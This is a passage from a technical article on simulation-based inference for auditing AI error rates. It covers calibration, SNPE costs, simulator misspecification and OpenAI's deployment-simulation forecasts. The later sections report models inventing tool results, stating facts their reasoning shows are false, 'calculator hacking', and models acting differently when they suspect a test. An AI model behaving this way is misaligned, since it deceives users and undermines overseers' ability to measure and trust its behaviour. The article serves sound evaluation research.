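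An analyst with an amortised network can also recalibrate its intervals. If the network's 99% upper bounds exceed the true rate in only 95% of simulated tests, the analyst can report them as 95% bounds. This corrects the average coverage, but the bounds could still be wrong for particular observations.

Balancing changes the training instead. Delaunoy and colleagues first developed it for neural ratio estimation, in which a classifier distinguishes real pairs of θ and x from shuffled ones. The classifier is balanced if:

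average output for real pairs + average output for shuffled pairs = 1

For example, averages of 0.75 and 0.25 are balanced, but 0.85 and 0.25 are not. Training penalises any departure from this condition. Delaunoy proves that a balanced classifier tends to be less confident than the ideal one, in the sense that the ratio of the ideal output to the actual output averages at least 1 over real pairs. The ideal classifier is itself balanced, so the penalty doesn't rule it out.

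The method also extends to NPE, because the ratio of the posterior to the prior can be converted into a classifier's output. In Delaunoy's experiments, balanced methods were often either underconfident or close to calibrated. But the theorem is about averages, so individual posteriors can still be too narrow. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 is also balanced, even though it has learned nothing from the data.

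Delaunoy proposes Bayesian neural networks for very small simulation budgets. These networks have a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single set of weights. The analyst draws many sets of weights and averages the posteriors they give. When there are few simulations, many different sets of weights fit them, so the average is wide. Delaunoy developed a prior over the weights specifically for simulation-based inference and found less overconfidence than in similar methods without Bayesian networks. The method needs no balancing penalty, and because it can work with few training simulations, it would suit a simulated population of language model agents that costs $2 per run.

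### What it costs to check SNPE

An auditor can test an amortised network on 200 simulated observations by running the simulator 200 times, and the network then returns each posterior in milliseconds. Neural likelihood and ratio estimation also avoid retraining, but their Markov chain Monte Carlo runs take longer. In one example from Deistler and colleagues, 200 of these Monte Carlo runs took about seven hours.

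SNPE has to start again for every test observation. The original analysis takes 5,000 simulations, in ten rounds of 500. Repeating it for 200 test observations takes another million, plus 200 to generate the observations. The next table compares this with NPE, assuming NPE needs 50,000 simulations for similar accuracy. The costs are for arrangement B, where each simulation consists of 200 new model calls at 0.08 cents per call.

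| | NPE | SNPE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulations for the analysis | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost of the analysis | $8,000 | $800 |
| Extra simulations for 200 tests | 200 | 1,000,200 |
| Cost of the tests | $32 | $160,032 |
| Extra rounds of training | 0 | 2,000 |

SNPE saves 45,000 simulations in the original analysis, but running it on nine test observations would use up that saving. If each round of training takes five minutes, the 2,000 extra rounds would take about a week on one machine.

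The auditor could use only 20 test observations, but this would still take 100,000 simulations, 20 times as many as the analysis. Twenty tests are enough to detect a large error. If the posteriors were half as wide as they should be, their 95% intervals would contain the true value in about 13 of the 20 tests instead of 19.

These repeated runs also test only the procedure, not the network used in the real analysis. Hermans and colleagues point out that each SNPE run trains a new network, whereas an amortised network can be tested and then used for the analysis itself. SNPE could therefore work well in all 20 tests but go wrong in an early round of the real analysis.

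### A cheaper check with truncated proposals

TSNPE, which is SNPE with truncated proposals, avoids most of this extra work because the auditor can test its final network inside the final region without retraining. Delaunoy notes that truncated methods are no longer subject to the 2021 study's warning that sequential methods are impractical to check.

In the 6-in-200 example, the auditor draws 200 rates from the prior between 0.4% and 10%, simulates a test at each, and compares the network's posteriors with the known rates. The auditor must also limit the posteriors to this range, because the known rates come only from there. This takes 200 simulations instead of a million, and it checks the network at low rates, where a check over the whole prior would run few simulations.

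However, the check can't detect that an earlier round cut off part of the true posterior. If the region had wrongly shrunk to between 2% and 4%, every test rate would also lie in that range, and the network could pass. The auditor should run some simulations just outside the region. At a rate of 4.5%, about one simulated test in 11 gives exactly six flags, compared with one in six at 3%. So many matches outside the region would show that the upper limit of 4% was too low.

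## When the simulator does not match the deployed system

Simulation-based calibration and expected coverage test a method on data from the simulator. A network can pass both tests and still give a wrong answer about the deployed model if the simulator is wrong. Statisticians call a simulator misspecified if no value of θ makes it generate data as the real process does.

In the earlier example, the chatbot gives wrong doses at a rate of 3%, and all of these errors come from 5% of patient questions. An auditor asks 20 questions ten times each, and the judge flags six answers, all to the same question. The auditor's simulator wrongly assumes that every answer has the same chance θ of being wrong, independently of the others.

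The auditor can't detect the mistake from the total number of flags alone. Six flags in 200 answers is an ordinary result for this simulator, so ABC and NPE both give a posterior with a standard deviation of 1.28 percentage points. But with only 20 questions, the share of wrong doses has a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so the posterior is much too narrow.

A second summary, the number of questions with at least one flag, exposes the mistake. When the simulator produces six flags, they fall on five or six different questions 89% of the time and on a single question about one time in 20 million.

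*Model Misspecification in ABC* (Frazier, Robert and Rousseau, 2017) therefore defines a simulator as misspecified for ABC when no θ can reproduce the observed summaries. By this definition, the auditor's simulator is adequate for the total alone but misspecified for the pair. The paper points out that misspecification is more likely when there are more summaries than parameters.

### How rejection ABC reacts

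If the auditor uses both summaries and requires exact matches, rejection ABC would accept about one draw in four billion, so 100,000 simulations would almost certainly produce no matches. The same simulations would produce more than 200 matches for an unremarkable observation, such as six flags on six questions, so getting none is a clear warning of a mismatch.

Setting the tolerance by quantile removes this warning. If the auditor keeps the closest 1%, they will accept about 1,000 values however poor the match. Most of these values come from simulations with three to five flags on two to four questions. The mean of the accepted values is just under 2.5%, compared with 3.5% when the auditor uses the total alone. The estimate falls because this simulator can get close to "one question" only by producing fewer flags.

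Frazier and colleagues prove that, with a suitable tolerance and enough data, plain rejection ABC converges to the θ whose summaries come closest to the observed ones. This is the true θ for any reasonable distance if the simulator is right, but if the simulator is wrong, the estimate depends on which distance the analyst chooses, and the intervals no longer have reliable coverage.

Regression adjustment can worsen the effects of a mismatch between the simulator and the real system. Frazier and colleagues tested this on datasets of 100 measurements from a normal distribution with an unknown mean. The simulator used a variance of 1, while the real variance was 1, 2 or 3, and the summaries were the sample mean and sample variance. For each real variance, they analysed 1,000 datasets and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the true mean.

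| Real variance | Plain rejection ABC | Linear adjustment | Neural network adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (simulator correct) | 98% | 94% | 95% |
| 2 | 96% | 72% | 73% |
| 3 | 91% | 46% | 42% |

At a real variance of 3, the simulated variances are still close to 1, so the adjustment has to correct for a difference of about 2, and a small error in its slope causes a large shift. The linear method's intervals were also 0.38 long at all three variances, although a correct interval would have grown from 0.39 to 0.68.

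### How neural methods react

NPE relies on the same kind of extrapolation as regression adjustment. The training loss measures the accuracy of the posterior only on data that the simulator produces. An observation of six flags on one question would lie far outside the training set, so training does not determine the network's output there. The network would still return a posterior, perhaps a narrow one, and NPE has no acceptance rate that would reveal the problem.

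*Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (Cannon, Ward and Schmon, 2022) tests NPE, neural likelihood estimation and neural ratio estimation on a similar problem with normally distributed data. All three were accurate when the simulator was right. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the observed data raised the data's standard deviation from 1 to about 2.2. Across simulated datasets of this size, the sample standard deviation has a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so the observed value was about 17 standard deviations above the training average. All three posteriors became unusable, and those from NPE and likelihood estimation did not overlap at all. Retraining from different random starts always reduced accuracy by a similar amount, but the errors varied unpredictably, so an analyst could not correct them by subtracting a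 known bias.

When the simulator is wrong, even the exact posterior can be misleading, and the network may also fail to approximate that posterior. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) separates these two errors by comparing NPE with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which uses the likelihood. The two methods gave essentially equal posteriors when the simulator was right and considerably different ones when it was wrong. A mismatch can therefore distort NPE's results more than those of a conventional analysis with the same faulty assumptions.

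This extra damage does not always occur. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx, 2024) used NPE to estimate the mean of a normal distribution and added one outlier of up to 100 in either direction. The network's estimate moved by the same amount as the exact posterior mean, so the error in this case came entirely from assuming there were no outliers.

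SNPE's rounds can make the problem worse. Cannon and colleagues left sequential methods out of their study because a poor early posterior determines where the next simulations are run, so later rounds are unlikely to improve it much. In the dosing example, later rounds also would not fill the gap in the training data, because the simulator almost never puts six flags on one question at any plausible θ.

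### Detecting the mismatch

The most common check is the posterior predictive check. The auditor draws values of θ from the estimated posterior, simulates a dataset at each and compares these datasets with the observation. With the posterior for 6 flags in 200, only about one simulated test in 30,000 has six or more flags on a single question. The auditor has to choose a feature that reveals the mismatch, such as the number of flags per question, because comparing total flags would find nothing wrong.

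A check can fail because the simulator is wrong or because the network is badly trained. The auditor can find out which by simulating from the whole prior. If no θ gives anything like the observation, more training will not help.

Frazier and colleagues propose two checks for ABC that reuse its stored simulations. One is to plot the acceptance rate against the tolerance. With one parameter and a correct simulator, the rate falls roughly in a straight line as the tolerance shrinks, while the tolerance exceeds the random variation in the summaries. With a misspecified simulator, the curve bends and reaches almost zero when the tolerance is still well above zero. In the normal example, the bend became visible once the real variance exceeded about 1.33.

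The other check compares the posterior means from plain and regression-adjusted ABC, which should nearly agree if the simulator is right. The analyst repeats the comparison on simulated datasets and uses the 95th percentile of those differences as the threshold for a suspicious result. The check detected the wrong variance in 96% of datasets when the real variance was 2 and in 99% when it was 3.

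For neural methods, an analyst can measure how far the observation's learned summary lies from those of simulated data. An unusually large distance is a reason to distrust the posterior. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* proposes such a test and reports that posteriors deteriorate gradually as the mismatch grows.

Learned summaries can miss some mismatches, though. The auditor's simulator assumes that answers are independent, and under that assumption the total number of flags contains all the information about θ. A network trained on the simulator therefore doesn't need to retain which questions were flagged, and its summary of the real test could look like that of any other test with six flags. It is safer to also check some features that are irrelevant to θ under the simulator.

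### Repairs and their cost in precision

The best repair is to improve the simulator. In the dosing example, a hierarchical model with a separate error rate for each question could produce the observed pattern. The posterior would be wider, but only because 20 questions contain less information than the auditor had assumed.

When the analyst doesn't know what is wrong with the simulator, an explicit error model can allow for a mismatch. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (Ward, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) treats the observation as simulated data plus an unknown error. The method estimates what the data would have been without the error and applies NPE to that estimate. The estimated errors also show which summaries the simulator fails to reproduce. On artificially misspecified examples, the method performed well, while ordinary NPE gave misleading and erratic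 posteriors.

The posterior widens as the analyst allows for a larger error. If the auditor with 6 flags in 200 responses allows the count to be off by a random error with a standard deviation of 3, the posterior's standard deviation rises from 1.28 to about 1.9 percentage points, even if the simulator is accurate. Because the allowed error averages zero, it would not correct for a judge that consistently misses half the wrong doses.

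Another approach adds adjustment parameters that account for the mismatch in each summary statistic. It began with a method that approximates the likelihood of the summaries with a normal distribution. The approach also inspired the two-step ABC method in *Robustifying Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2025), which is less sensitive to misspecification than plain or regression-adjusted ABC. *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference* (2023) presents a sequential neural method that detects and corrects misspecification at the same time.

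Wu and colleagues instead add contaminated data to NPE's training set. Besides the normal mean, they studied a model of quick decisions in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a boundary and then presses a button. One parameter is the time spent seeing the image and moving the hand. This time has to be shorter than the fastest response, so a single accidental keypress after 0.01 seconds can distort the estimates of this and the other parameters.

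After retraining on simulations in which each response had a 10% chance of being a random guess with a random delay, the network tolerated contamination in about 25% of responses. Before retraining, one contaminated response could make it fail. Of the delay distributions tested, a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values, worked best overall.

The retrained network was less precise on clean data. Its efficiency fell by 9% for the normal mean and by up to 43% in the decision model, where average errors also grew noticeably. A 43% loss is like discarding 43% of the data, so an auditor would need about 75% more queries to compensate. Simulating less contamination reduced the loss, but the network then tolerated a smaller share of bad data.

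The protection also depends on simulating the right kind of contamination. When Wu and colleagues drew the delays evenly from 0 to 20 seconds, the network was most robust to very slow responses but failed sooner with very fast ones. An auditor could train on tests in which the judge sometimes guesses, which would help with careless labels but not with wrong doses that cluster on a few questions.

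Generalised Bayesian methods replace the likelihood with a loss that measures how poorly θ fits the data:

p(θ | x) ∝ p(θ) × exp(−β × n × loss(θ; x))

where n is the number of data points and β controls how quickly the posterior narrows as data accumulate. If the loss is the average negative log-likelihood and β is 1, this is Bayes' rule. The log-likelihood gives extreme values a lot of influence, so Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, use a loss that gives less weight to data points far from the rest. They train a network to estimate the likelihood, use its gradients in the loss, and choose β so that the intervals have approximately correct coverage. They prove that a small amount of contamination can have only a limited effect on the posterior, and that ordinary neural likelihood estimation has no such limit.

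Bharti and colleagues tested the new method on 100 draws from the g-and-k distribution, about 10% of which were shifted by 50 units. Its 95% regions contained the true parameters in all 20 runs, while those from ordinary likelihood estimation contained them in none. Coverage was 15% for a version of NPE with robust summaries. The robust sequential likelihood method had the lowest mean squared error, but its coverage was 0%.

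The method also gives less weight to genuine extreme values, which may be informative. It is designed for outliers in continuous data, so an auditor could use it for response times or token counts, but it is poorly suited to a judge's binary labels.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

Researchers tested these repairs mainly on mismatches they had created themselves, although Wu and colleagues also used real response times. For AI models, the best public evidence on real mismatches comes from OpenAI, which forecast how often its models would misbehave after release and then checked the forecasts. The errors in those forecasts show how far a realistic simulation can be from real use, although OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, uses neither ABC nor SNPE.

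Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model and remove identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Use a language model as the judge to label 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and take the share of flagged responses as the forecast.
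5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the outcomes, and the others retrospectively. They registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then revised them after the release, once they had improved the simulation but before they looked at the outcomes.

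Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where its rate changed by at least 1.5 times. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, were right in seven (54%). All 13 cases involved disallowed content such as hate or extremism. With only 13 cases, the simulation's result is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 64%, even if the cases were independent. Without the 1.5-fold condition, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16.

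Developers also can't apply that condition before release, because they don't yet know which rates will change. A fairer comparison is with a forecast that every rate will stay the same. Across all 20 behaviours, deployment simulation was no better overall than this forecast (p = 0.66). It was more accurate for 11 of the 20, including eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The next table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 responses.

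| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts its own reasoning indicates are false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in misstated tool results almost exactly. But on the measure Williams and colleagues used, its error on fabricated facts cancelled out the gain from that prediction.

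The simulation's largest forecasting error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low and predicted a fall, but the rate tripled. The simulation was better at finding the behaviour than at forecasting its rate. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated review of that model's simulated responses would have found it before release.

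To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own deployment. The model and conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference came from the replay environment, meaning the software and tools around the model. This environment caused the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst miss would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. They suspect the main cause was that the replay generated responses with different software from ChatGPT, which they have since changed.

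Tools are harder to replay because web pages and files change, and it would be dangerous to let an unreleased model act on live systems. In a separate study of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, a language model simulated the tools' replies. When a second model compared a real session with a simulated one, it initially picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the first model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool replies and read-only network access.

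The same judge labelled the simulated and the real responses, so the forecasts could look accurate in all of these comparisons even if the judge missed half of all cases.

### Models that suspect a test

A simulated deployment can also differ from real use because the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or an evaluation. It labelled as evaluations 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests. Replaying real conversations therefore seems to avoid most of the cues that reveal a test.

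In one group of traditional alignment tests, Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Such a mention does not by itself mean that the model changed its behaviour, but a simulator of the test should allow for the possibility that it did.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test conversations and never in real use. Let θ be its rate of misbehaviour in real use, and let k be the factor by which suspicion multiplies that rate. The rate in the test is then:

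test rate = θ × (0.04 + 0.96k)

If the auditor measures a test rate of 1.08%, θ could be 1.08% (if suspicion makes no difference), 3% (if it cuts misbehaviour to a third) or 27% (if it prevents misbehaviour entirely). The test results fit all three equally well. More queries of the same kind would make the estimate of the test rate more precise but would not show which value of θ is right. SNPE could estimate θ and k together, but which combination it favoured would depend on the prior for k.

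### Why more simulations don't help, and what does

More simulations bring an estimated posterior closer to the one the simulator implies. If the simulator treats clustered errors as independent, the posterior for the total number of flags will have a standard deviation of 1.28 points however many simulations are run.

Sample size does not explain the miss on calculator hacking either. The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases in the roughly 200,000 conversations available for replay. Chance could explain a true rate of up to about 4.4 per 100,000, but not 35.2, which would have produced about 70 cases. Replaying 20 million conversations would have precisely estimated the rate in the wrong environment. Adapting a trained network, as Zhang and colleagues do, has the same limitation because it needs runs from a correct simulator.

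Data from the deployment can correct the error. If people label 1,000 randomly chosen real responses and the true rate is 3%, they can estimate it without any simulation, with a standard deviation of about 0.54 percentage points. Comparing this estimate with the test rate also gives an estimate of k, which a developer could use as a prior for the next version, although a new model may react to tests differently.

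Past forecasts can supply a realistic error model in the same way. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the logarithms of these errors followed a normal distribution, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would have a 95% interval from about 3 to 32. Under that distribution, fewer than one forecast in a million would be off by a factor of 21, but one of OpenAI's 60 forecasts was. The error model therefore needs to allow for occasional large misses, which makes the intervals for rare but serious behaviours very wide.

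Deployment data also go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that a behaviour's rate typically varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. They suggest using the most recent conversations. Even so, OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

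Outside auditors rarely have access to a deployed system's conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulations with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more.
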